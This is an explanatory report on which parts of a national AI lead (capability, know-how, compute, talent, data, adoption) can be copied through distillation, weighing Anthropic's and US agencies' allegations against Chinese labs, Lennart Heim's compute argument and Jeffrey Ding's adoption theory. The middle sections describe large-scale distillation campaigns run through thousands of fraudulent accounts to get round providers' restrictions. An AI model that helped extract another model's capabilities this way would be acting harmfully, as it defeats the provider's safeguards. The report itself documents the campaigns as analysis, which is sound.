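# Which parts of a national AI lead can be copied through model outputs

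## The six parts of a national AI lead, and what distillation is

In 2026 the United States leads the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and China is its nearest rival. A company in a trailing country can learn from a leading model without seeing inside it, by asking the model questions and training its own model on the answers. Engineers call this distillation. How much of a country's lead a rival can copy this way depends on what the lead consists of.

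Suppose a laboratory buys a million answers from the best model on the market. Most are records of long programming tasks, in which the model reads files, runs commands and corrects its own mistakes. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in a newsletter on AI research, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange (a token is a word or a piece of one). At that rate, the million answers would total 10 to 25 billion tokens. The developers of Olmo 3, an openly documented American model, trained it on a set of example answers of about 20 billion tokens.

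The laboratory now has a lot of teaching material, which it can train on as often as it likes. It does not have the model, because the file of numbers that makes the model work is still on the seller's servers, along with the code and data that produced it. The purchase also doesn't immediately change the laboratory's chips or staff, or how its country's hospitals and factories work. Some of these gaps may matter little once the laboratory has the answers, but others may matter a great deal.

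### The six parts

A national AI lead is a country's advantage over others in AI. It has six parts: model capability, training know-how, compute stock, talent, data and adoption capacity.

Model capability is what a trained model can do, as shown in tests and real work. In early 2026, for example, no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6, from the American company Anthropic, at navigating multi-step computer tasks, according to Interconnects.

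Training know-how means the methods, judgement and engineering that go into a frontier model, one of the most capable models of its day. *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026) gives the example of a training recipe, the sequence of steps engineers use to optimise a model. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that such secrets often fit into a few sentences.

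Talent is the people who develop AI and put it to use. *The Weakest Link*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), distinguishes the scientists who have new ideas from three kinds of engineer: those who build the software for fast experiments, those who run the data centres and those who turn models into usable products. Talent overlaps with know-how because much of what people know is not written down. A firm that knows how last year's model was made can make it again, but it needs talented people to work out how to make the next one.

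Data is what models learn from, and different stages of training need different kinds. According to ARI, models need trillions of raw tokens for general knowledge, millions of curated examples for following instructions, and millions of tasks with solutions, or interactive environments, for advanced reasoning. The company Mercor, for example, supplies data collections to leading American laboratories. It is hard to judge whether this part can be copied, because answers bought from a model are themselves data. A buyer may get useful data without getting any of the data the leader used.

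Compute stock is the AI chips that a country's firms own or can use for research, training or serving (running a finished model for its users). CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index from a Washington think tank, places 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI in the United States and China. Compute is also the part of a lead that a government can most directly withhold, through export controls, which forbid firms to sell certain goods abroad without a licence. The United States began its broad controls on advanced chips for China in October 2022, according to the Belfer Center's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index*. Since 19 November 2026, a licence requirement also covers advanced chips in foreign data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote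 Access* (2026).

Finally, adoption capacity is the skills, organisations, infrastructure and institutions that let a whole economy use AI. Old computer systems, for example, weaken it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a framework from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), cites a congressional finding that outdated systems in American public services hinder the use of AI. It also suggests that countries with fewer such systems could sometimes move faster.

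### Where the breakdown comes from, and why adoption is in it

Most lists of this kind come from the "AI triad" of algorithms, data and computing power. Computer scientists had long used this division. CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy* brought it to policymakers in 2020, summarizing it this way: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." The paper's main example is GPT-3, a text generator from the American company OpenAI. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words, filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes, designed an algorithm with around 175 billion adjustable numbers and ran it on powerful computers for days.

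The triad is a good account of how to build a model but is less useful for comparing countries, and later work has added to it. Toner treats the finished model as a separate asset from the three inputs. The Belfer Center index scores countries' AI on eight criteria, including human capital, economic resources and the accuracy of a country's top models. Stanford University's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) compares 36 countries on 42 indicators.

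Adoption often gets little space in these exercises. None of the Belfer Center's eight headings covers it. GAO compiled a long list of indicators from seven earlier frameworks, and far more of them cover papers, patents, graduates and supercomputers than direct measures of use, such as the number of businesses using AI. Yet GAO defines competitiveness as how well a nation "develops or deploys" AI compared with others, and it warns that nations that mainly develop AI may miss the long-term benefits of deploying it.

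Schneider and Mittelsteadt, in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, reached a similar point in 2023 by starting from the triad. They argued that an American edge in algorithms or chips could fade, and that policy should therefore turn to spreading AI through the economy. They compared AI to electricity, which took more than five decades to transform manufacturing because factories had to change their layouts and workers had to learn new skills. Adoption belongs on the list whether or not it decides national power, as a stronger theory holds. If the list left it out, a rival with an equally good model would count as level with the leader even if hardly anyone in its economy could use that model.

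Many indices also include money, energy and regulation. This report includes them through their effects on the six parts. For instance, a shortage of electricity leaves chips idle.

### How distillation works

In distillation, developers train one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The student has usually already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text.

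The developers first choose prompts, the questions and tasks for the teacher, based on the skill they want to copy. They then collect the teacher's answers, typically through an application programming interface (API), a paid connection that lets business customers send requests to a model from their own software.

Developers then filter the answers, throwing out wrong or useless ones, and may translate, rewrite or score the rest. In a project from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), a Reuters investigation that drew on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes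 the project. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to reuse the result of one expensive query. Filtering takes some skill because a teacher's answers can unexpectedly make a student worse, which Interconnects says researchers have found many times.

The student then trains on the examples through supervised fine-tuning, which is further training in which a model learns to reproduce example answers. The student reads a prompt and predicts the example answer token by token. Wherever it gives a low probability to the token that comes next, the training procedure adjusts the student's internal numbers to raise that probability. After enough examples, the student answers new prompts of the same kind in a manner similar to the teacher's.

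Many developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks itself and receives a reward for success. A student might write twenty versions of a program. An automatic check runs each one, and training makes the student more likely to use the approaches that passed. A teacher can help by supplying tasks or grading attempts against written criteria. But Interconnects points out that the student has to generate the attempts itself. Doing so takes up most of the computing power used in this stage.

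Distillation is common and not in itself illegal. Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones, and academics distil commercial models for research. The dispute is over companies distilling their rivals' models. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing systems, and in September 2026 US authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

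### Two meanings of the word

The term comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, where it meant something narrower. Their student learned from the teacher's probabilities. A model that classifies pictures computes a score z for each possible label and turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The number T, the temperature, controls how far the probabilities spread out. Say a teacher looks at a photograph and gives "dog" a score of 6, "wolf" 3 and "car" 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are about 95, 5 and 0.2 percent. At T = 3 they are about 67, 24 and 9 percent, and it becomes much easier to see that the teacher finds the animal far more like a wolf than like a car. A bare label, "dog", contains none of that. Hinton and his co-authors called the spread-out probabilities soft targets and trained the student on a weighted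 average of two errors:

L = a · T² · H(soft targets, student at temperature T) + (1 − a) · H(correct label, student)

H is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly the student's probabilities predict the target, and a sets the balance between the two terms. The corrections that soft targets produce shrink in proportion to 1/T². The factor T² offsets this, so changing the temperature doesn't change the balance.

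Each time a language model extends a text, it computes the same sort of probabilities over all the tokens that could come next, then picks one. Customers receive the chosen tokens but generally not the full probabilities, so Interconnects judges the 2015 method impossible with models behind an API. People now use "distillation" to mean training on the teacher's text, a form of synthetic data (training data that a model has written). The rest of this report uses the word in this later sense.

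### What a buyer of answers sees

A buyer sees what the model writes. When the model works as an agent, the buyer also sees its actions, such as which files it opens, which commands it runs, and what it tries after an error.

Distillation does not give the buyer a model's weights, also called parameters, which are the numbers set during training. A leading model's weights probably fill a file of several terabytes. Toner calls models the companies' crown jewels, because a thief with that file would have the model's full abilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. Distillation also does not provide the training data or the code, and it usually does not provide the full reasoning that many recent models produce before they answer. OpenAI hides this reasoning by default. Google at first showed users the reasoning of its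 Gemini models but quickly stopped, probably for fear of distillation, according to Interconnects.

Open-weight models differ because anyone can download their parameters and run them. *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* (Fedasiuk, 2026) describes the policy debate in Washington set off by one such model, Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets its capability directly and can also read its output probabilities, which makes even the 2015 method possible. The download may not include the training data or the code.

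### Leak, substitute or leave alone

There are three possible findings for each of the six parts. Outputs leak a part if the rival acquires that part through them. For example, a capability would have leaked if a student trained on the million programming answers went on to do such tasks as well as its teacher. Outputs substitute for a part if they reduce the rival's need for it without supplying it. A laboratory that buys examples instead of generating them on its own chips needs fewer chips for that job, though it owns no more than before. Distillation leaves a part alone if the answers don't change the rival's position on it. A part can get more than one finding, since some capabilities might pass to a student far more easily than others.

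A part of the lead that does not spread through model outputs may still spread in other ways. Researchers publish papers and change employers, taking what they know with them. Toner also lists several cases of theft. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information on how the company develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of stealing trade secrets, many of them about Google's AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor.

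These other routes make the evidence harder to interpret. If a laboratory buys a million answers, hires two engineers from the leader and releases a much better model six months later, the improvement alone is not enough to tell whether the answers or the engineers produced it. Measuring the effect of the answers requires comparing the result with what the same laboratory would have achieved with the engineers but without the answers.

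## Two views of what copying takes from the leader

American AI companies and the US government believe that Chinese labs are copying much of the American lead through model outputs. Lennart Heim, who studies computing power and AI policy, argues that the lasting part of the lead is the stock of chips, which nobody can obtain through model outputs. Anthropic has made the fullest case for the first view but also agrees with much of the second.

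### What the companies reported

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the China committee of the US House of Representatives a memo about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap R1 model had shaken the technology industry a year earlier. According to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI accused the company of trying to "free-ride on the capabilities developed by OpenAI and other US frontier labs" as it trained R1's successor. Lawfare reports that Google has also disclosed a campaign in which someone sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini models.

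Anthropic's figures are far larger. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), the company said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 accounts it called fraudulent. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It said it had traced each campaign to a company "with high confidence" from technical records, and that in some cases other firms had seen the same actors on their own systems.

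A second disclosure came in a letter that Anthropic sent to two senators on 10 June, reported by Freifeld (2026) in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges, made through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, to operators affiliated with Alibaba. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic also told the senators that distillation could help China reach the abilities of Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic had released it only to selected partners. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

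| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | Skills it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | reasoning as an agent, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding as an agent, using and coordinating software tools |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | reasoning as an agent, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
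| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers against written criteria, safe replies to politically sensitive questions |

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October 2026 companion to a report by a Washington think tank, counts more than 44.8 million exchanges across the two disclosures. SCSP rightly labels the numbers allegations by the provider, because Anthropic sells the product at issue and competes with the companies it accuses.

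Even if every figure is correct, a count of exchanges measures how hard a laboratory tried and is weak evidence of how much it gained. DeepSeek, the most famous of the four, accounts for under 1 percent of the February total. It may have gained very little, or it may have gained a lot, since some of its requests used Claude as the grader for reinforcement learning, and a good grader can improve a model over many rounds of training.

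In the February disclosure, MiniMax's response to a new model supports the companies' case better than the totals do. Anthropic says that when it released the model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. If that is typical, followers can start copying a capability from about the day it goes on sale. They can buy answers from the version that worked without paying for the leader's years of research, including all the ideas that failed.

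### What the government added

On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill that would require the government to identify companies that copy American models through their outputs, list them publicly and decide whether to restrict trade with them. The next day Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, sent a memo to federal agencies. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* quotes him accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models. He promised to share intelligence with American companies and help them build defences.

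At that point the government was largely repeating what the companies had reported. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted laboratories. The scale and persistence of the campaigns suggested that the models' answers were valuable to Chinese companies, but the public record did not yet show how central they were to any one company's work.

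On 8 September the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that the agencies said these companies had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies wrote that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement—of their AI development strategy". They accused Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to train Kimi K2 and Kimi K3.

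The agencies also criticized DeepSeek's widely cited training cost of 5.6 million dollars, which had persuaded many people that clever engineering could produce a frontier model cheaply. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports their objection that this sum leaves out the cost of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. That is a fair accounting point, whatever the missing amount turns out to be. A training cost that excludes data obtained from another model is weaker evidence of the developer's efficiency.

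The agencies were more careful about Beijing's role. They wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but did not say that the government ordered them. This fits a Reuters review, carried by AsiaOne, which found that Chinese government documents encourage distillation as a way to spread AI through industry but do not instruct companies to distil American models.

The details in these press accounts cover which models each company queried, when, and for what skills. They do not show what share of a finished Chinese model's ability came from the answers, so they do not establish a claim as strong as "core". The agencies may have classified evidence of that share. American officials still seem confident. One told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap.

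### Anthropic's case for a lead of one to two years

The fullest argument for the first view is Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay of 14 May that imagines two possible outcomes of the competition between the United States and China. Anthropic divides that competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, meaning who develops the most capable models
- domestic adoption, meaning who puts AI to use best in business and government
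- global distribution, meaning whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on
- resilience, meaning who stays politically stable through the economic change

Anthropic ranks intelligence first. It expects the abilities of the best models to bring the most consequential geopolitical changes, and it thinks customers at home and abroad will mostly choose the more capable product. But it warns that if China put slightly weaker models to work faster and sold them cheaply around the world, it could gain advantages that outweigh its deficit in intelligence.

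Anthropic regards compute as the most important ingredient of a frontier model, and the United States and its allies are far ahead in it. Yet Anthropic put the best American systems only "at least several months" ahead of the best Chinese ones. The essay credits Chinese laboratories with world-class talent, but Anthropic doesn't think talent alone would be enough to keep them this close. In its account, they also get hold of American chips despite the export controls, either by smuggling them or by using data centres abroad, and they get hold of American models. As Anthropic sees it, this gets them close to the frontier for far less than it cost to reach, with the United States in effect covering part of the cost.

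Access to models here covers both distillation and using an American model as a research assistant, for instance to write the code for an experiment. A laboratory that uses a model as an assistant may finish its own next model sooner even if it trains on none of the answers. The distinction matters for estimating what distillation alone has contributed, but Anthropic mostly treats the two together.

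Anthropic argues that the United States might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if it closed off China's access to both chips and models. In its favourable scenario for 2028, American laboratories release models that are a large step forward, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. In its unfavourable scenario, the United States takes no further action, Chinese models trail by a few months, and a government push for adoption lets China get more out of its models than the United States gets out of its better ones.

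Anthropic argues that a lead in AI would last because an advantage in compute compounds. A laboratory with more chips can run more experiments and find more improvements in method. These improvements depend on compute and get more out of each chip, but they cannot replace chips. As models do more of the research, the laboratory with the best model also has the best help in building the next one. A follower with few chips and no access to the leader's model falls further behind with each round of development. In this account, distillation now interrupts that process by giving the follower a large part of what the leader gains in each round.

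The reasoning is coherent, but the forecast is hard to check. Anthropic does not say how it reached 12 to 24 months, or how much of the gain would come from stopping distillation and how much from closing the gaps in chip controls. This matters for policy because if nearly all of the gain came from chip controls, a campaign against distillation would add only a few weeks to the lead. Anthropic also has an obvious commercial interest in rules that keep cheaper rivals away from its outputs, although that doesn't make it wrong.

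### How good the copies are, and how many chips they need

In the April memo, Kratsios conceded that the copies do not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*. That concession is in tension with the idea of a stolen lead. The security association ASIS International reports his fuller claim that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear comparable on select benchmarks (standard tests for models) at a fraction of the cost. Kratsios also predicted that as detection improved, companies that had built on "such fragile foundations" would have little reason to trust their own models.

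The memo's complaint is partly about money. If a copy does nine jobs in ten as well as the original and costs a fifth as much, many customers will buy the copy. The leader then loses income that would have paid for its next model, even though only its own model can do the tenth job. Over several years, this harm could erode the lead. It differs from the harm of a rival having the original model, and people who describe models as "stolen" tend to confuse the two.

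In February, Anthropic wrote that distillation undermines export controls because it gives Chinese laboratories another way to close the gap those controls are meant to preserve. The same passage said that distilling at scale requires advanced chips. The May essay repeats that distillation depends on compute, arguing that Chinese laboratories would find it harder with less because doing it well takes a minimum amount. It may seem odd that distillation can help laboratories get around a shortage of chips if it also requires them.

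Both claims can be true at once. In a made-up example, a laboratory needs 100 units of compute to reach a certain level on its own, and 60 if it can train on a leader's answers. If export controls cut its compute from 120 units to 80, it can still reach that level, but only through distillation. If they cut it to 50, it can't reach that level either way. Anthropic's complaint that distillation undermines the controls holds in the first case, and its remark that the controls also limit distillation holds in the second.

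Nobody has published how much computing power it takes to make a good model with and without distillation. Chip controls would hardly be undermined if distillation cut the requirement from 100 units to 95, but if it cut the requirement to 10, they would have to block almost all chips to matter, at least for making a single good model.

Anthropic says the rapid progress of Chinese laboratories depended "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It concludes that the many people who took this progress as proof that export controls had failed, and that innovation could get round them, misread the evidence. Heim had looked at much the same progress a year earlier and also concluded that the controls were worth keeping, but for a different reason.

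### Heim's argument that compute is what lasts

Heim set out the second view in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a commentary first published in the newsletter ChinaTalk on 29 April 2025. He begins by forecasting that China would probably match American models that year and advising readers not to panic when it happened. The forecast was too bold, given that Anthropic still saw a gap of several months in May 2026. But the rest of his argument doesn't depend on the forecast being exactly right, or on how the follower catches up. He assumes the follower has a competitive model and asks what that is worth, without discussing distillation.

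His main comparison is with manufacturing. A company with one factory can still make an excellent flagship product by putting all its machines on it. A competitor with ten factories can make the same product in far larger numbers, spread its fixed costs over more sales, and keep some machines free to try new products. The two companies would look equal to anyone who compared only their flagships.

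AI works the same way, Heim argues, because even American companies have used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models, with the rest going to experiments, other models and serving customers. A country with much less compute can therefore find enough for one high-priority training run, but this leaves less for everything else. Fewer of its companies can work at the frontier, they can train fewer models at the same time, and they have less capacity to run a finished model for customers at home or abroad. Export controls therefore have trouble preventing any single good model, so Heim thinks it is a mistake to judge them by whether one appears.

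Then there is labour. Heim asks the reader to think of AI systems as virtual employees, something like remote colleagues one has never met in person. Each takes a certain amount of compute to run, so a country's chips limit how many it can employ. Written out, with C for the compute available to run models and c for the compute one worker needs, the number of workers is

N = C / c

Heim estimates that the United States has roughly ten times China's compute, so it could run roughly ten times as many AI workers of the same quality. They would work on drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research itself, and the resulting growth would pay for more chips. A rival with a tenth of the compute could copy the best American model perfectly and still run only a tenth as many workers. On this view, America's real protection is "the capacity to deploy and integrate AI in the economy at scale".

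One objection to this argument is that distillation can change c in the formula. Developers often use distillation to put selected skills into smaller models that cost less to run. If Chinese companies got the same work from half the compute, a tenfold gap in chips would become a fivefold gap in workers. But American companies can do this too, as Google does with its Flash models, so distillation may not narrow the gap much.

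The phrase "of the same quality" raises a more serious difficulty. Counting workers makes sense when both sides' workers can do the job. If one country's model can find a dangerous flaw in widely used software and the other's can't, running ten times as many copies of the weaker model may not help. Anthropic has such cases in mind when it puts intelligence first. It argues that if a Chinese laboratory had reached the level of Mythos Preview before an American one, the Chinese government would have been the first to hold a system that can find such flaws and combine them without human help.

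Heim does not expect the flagship model to stay within reach forever. Developers trained a leading model on two chips in 2012 and on clusters of hundreds of thousands by 2025. If the largest training runs keep growing faster than a country's supply of chips, they will eventually need more than it can gather in one place, and parity between single models could end. Weaker chips make this worse, because the same work then requires more chips, more electricity and harder engineering to connect them. This argument resembles Anthropic's view that a lead compounds, but Heim does not discuss what Chinese laboratories take from American models' answers.

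Several organizations that hold the first view also accept that chips are important. Anthropic calls the race for AI leadership "in large part a race for compute", and says that serving customers requires compute, as training does. OpenAI wrote in a letter to congressional leaders about computing power that the American lead "will matter only if the United States can deploy AI" in service of its security and values. A person can believe that distillation is eroding the lead in models and also that the lead in chips is worth more. That person would disagree with Heim about how alarming the erosion is.

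### What the Chinese government replies

China's Ministry of Commerce has answered the accusations at least twice. It first did so after the release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, when American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build it and threatened sanctions. In the statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the spokesperson said that the charges "lack any actual evidence" and credited Chinese progress to years of basic research. The spokesperson added that Chinese models had appeared extremely soon after the American ones and that some were already world-leading.

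The ministry answered the September advisory within a day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), its spokesperson called distillation "a normal technical and commercial issue" and a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson said some American companies had disclosed distilling a large number of Chinese models, accused Washington of double standards and of wanting a monopoly in computing power and data, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if it acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials were a little more accommodating in private. AsiaOne reports that at meetings in Chengdu in July, they said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

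CSET's translators noticed that the July statement combines two defences: that Chinese companies did not distil American models, and that everybody distils. The second is much stronger, since distillation is routine. American critics reply that they object to the lack of permission. Distilling an openly released model under its licence is permitted, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their outputs.

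Whether a company has permission to copy a model matters little to the American lead. Permission determines whether the company has broken a contract or perhaps a law, but it doesn't affect what the student model learns. An American start-up that distils a Chinese model with its makers' permission gets as much from the answers as a company that breaks the rules to get them. If American companies do learn a good deal from Chinese models, as the ministry says, then copying runs in both directions, and counting only what flows from the United States to China overstates the net American loss.

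A short gap between an American release and a Chinese one could mean that the Chinese company had no time to copy and did the work itself, but it could also mean that copying is fast. Anthropic's account of MiniMax switching to a new model within a day supports the second explanation, at least for how soon a company can start collecting answers. Turning those answers into a finished model takes longer, and laboratories can collect from several generations of a teacher model along the way.

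### Where the views part

The two views differ on why Chinese models are close to American ones even though China has far fewer advanced chips. Anthropic says this is largely because Chinese laboratories borrow chips and model outputs. Heim says a laboratory can make one very good model with a small part of the leader's compute. The most direct test would be to cut off Chinese laboratories' access to the outputs and change nothing else. They would fall much further behind if Anthropic and the agencies are right, but only slightly further if Heim's explanation is enough.

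People who know the industry disagree about how much distillation contributes. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly gives Chinese companies a boost by letting them speed up or skip some phases of training. But she said it is unlikely to be the main reason they can follow so closely, and that other factors are at least as important.

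Events in late 2026 came close to providing this test. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, and said that new US restrictions on computing power could now push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses its computing power abroad. Z.AI's delay is some evidence that access to American models' answers mattered. But because both restrictions are now in force, it will be hard to tell which contributes more to any later delays.

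The dispute is partly about what a student model learns from its teacher. It might acquire nearly everything the teacher can do, only the skills its makers queried the teacher about, or little more than good scores on familiar tests. Kratsios's remarks suggest something closer to the last of these, while Anthropic's fear about Mythos Preview makes most sense if the truth is closer to the first. Both views also depend on how much compute a distiller still needs, which determines whether copying gets around chip controls or only weakens them.

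Even with all of those numbers, Anthropic and Heim could disagree about what a lead is for. Anthropic's best case is a year or two in which only one side has a decisive ability, while Heim's is an AI workforce many times larger, doing ordinary work every day. Which matters more depends on how much can happen in that year or two, and on whether companies, hospitals and ministries know how to use ten times as many AI workers.

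## The view that adoption matters more than invention

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country's rise to power depends on whether its companies, hospitals and ministries know how to use a new technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he studied the industrial revolutions since the eighteenth century and concluded that the countries that came out ahead had spread a major technology most widely through their economies, though some had not led in inventing it. If he is right, a rival that copies the best AI models gains something valuable, but less important than the ability to put them to use across its economy.

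Ding asks how new technology lets one advanced economy overtake another in productivity, meaning how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. This question is narrower than his title suggests, as he doesn't try to explain everything that made Britain or the United States powerful. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, a podcast interview from the European think tank ECIPE, he gives two reasons for choosing this measure. Productivity sustains growth in the long run, and countries have tended to become economic leaders first and to turn that into military and political influence afterwards.

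### Leading sectors and general-purpose technologies

Most scholars held instead that a country gets ahead by making the breakthroughs in a leading sector and keeping them to itself. A leading sector is a new industry that grows very fast, such as cotton textiles in eighteenth-century Britain or chemicals in nineteenth-century Germany. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, a review of the book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this view: great powers became dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors".

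Ding thinks general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, matter more. They keep improving, have uses in most industries and work together with other inventions. He counts AI among them but not electric cars, however well they sell. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* (2024), he points out that advances in AI improve electric cars, for instance by predicting when they will need maintenance, but advances in electric cars do little for AI.

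The two accounts differ on when the gains come. A leading sector pays off almost at once, while a general-purpose technology can take decades because all the industries that use it have to change how they work. When American factories adopted electricity, they at first only replaced the central steam engine with motors that each drove a group of machines. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the floor. Ding puts the delay between the electric dynamo and economy-wide gains in the United States at about four decades.

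Ding also disagrees with the leading-sector account about where a country gets its edge. In that account, the edge comes from invention, so it belongs to the country with the best laboratories. Ding argues that no country can easily monopolize all the innovations in a technology as basic as electricity or computing, so the edge goes to whichever country spreads the technology furthest through its economy.

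Finally, they expect different numbers of industries to grow. Some simple arithmetic shows why this matters. If an industry makes up a share s of the economy and its productivity grows by g, then productivity in the whole economy grows by roughly

G = Σᵢ sᵢ gᵢ

If an industry that makes up 3 percent of the economy doubles its productivity, economic output rises by about 3 percent. A technology that raises productivity by only 10 percent, but across industries that make up 70 percent of the economy, raises output by 7 percent. A country can therefore dominate a new industry and still fall behind a country that has made a smaller improvement across most of its economy.

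### Skill infrastructure

Ding explains the differences between countries mainly by their skill infrastructure, his term for the schools, engineering disciplines and technical associations that teach large numbers of people to apply a technology. He grants that other institutions matter, but he concentrates on skills because those institutions depend on them and because a shortage of skilled people is one of the biggest obstacles to adoption.

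Skill infrastructure supplies engineers and carries information between the people who develop a technology and the industries that use it. A new engineering discipline helps with both, because it turns scattered craft knowledge into standard methods that an average student can learn. Ding told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that mechanisation led to mechanical engineering, electrification to electrical engineering, and the computer to computer science.

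During Britain's industrial revolution, people learned applied mechanics at evening lectures in mechanics' institutes. By the late twentieth century, they took university degrees in computer science. In both cases, Ding is interested in how many competent people the system turned out. A government that believes in leading sectors will pay for the best researchers and try to stop their discoveries from leaking abroad, while one that accepts his theory will care more about what an ordinary engineering school teaches.

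### Three historical tests

Ding's earliest case is Britain between 1780 and 1840, when it pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands. Ding gives less weight to cotton textiles, the usual explanation, than to iron machinery, which spread more slowly but into far more industries. He credits this spread more to the large number of British mechanics who could put the new machines to work than to great inventors such as James Watt. He also considered Britain's cheap coal, but it does not explain why the Dutch made less use of the machines, since they could get cheap coal too by the time iron machinery took off in Britain.

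Britain lost its lead between 1870 and 1914. The United States overtook it in productivity, and Germany never did, although Germany had the stronger science. Ding traces the American rise to machine tools and interchangeable parts. When every part of a given kind has the same dimensions, workers can assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. American manufacturers applied this method to sewing machines, bicycles and many other goods. Universities founded with grants of public land taught practical mechanical engineering across the country, so the method spread well beyond the elite schools.

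Japan's challenge from 1960 to 2000 is a particularly useful test of the leading-sector theory because the theory made a clear prediction that failed. Japanese companies won large market shares in consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. Former secretary of state Henry Kissinger warned that Japan would eventually turn this strength into military power. In a poll from the late 1980s, more Americans saw a threat in Japan than in the Soviet Union. But Japan's productivity stalled after reaching about 90 percent of the American level.

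The pattern of the stall supports Ding's argument. Japanese productivity kept growing as fast as American productivity in industries that produced computers and communications equipment, but fell far behind in industries that used this equipment heavily. Japan had built centres of excellence at certain universities but trained too few software engineers overall, and it was less open than the United States to foreign students and workers. Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy also played a part, but a general slump would probably have slowed the makers of computers as well as the users. Another possible explanation is that the makers had to compete in world markets while many of the users, such as shops and banks, did not.

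The Soviet Union is a more extreme example of the same problem. It did very well on the usual measures of innovation, such as research spending and the number of science doctorates, and it launched the first satellite. Yet it never computerised on a large scale. Ding cites a 1969 CIA report that found the Soviet planned economy had no quick way of spreading new technology between organisations.

### German dyes and American chemical engineering

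The chemical industry is Ding's best example of how a country can keep its monopoly and still lose the wider economic competition. Before the First World War, German companies made about 90 percent of the world's synthetic dyes, the most advanced science-based product of the time. American universities were so far behind in chemistry that the best American students went to Germany for their doctorates.

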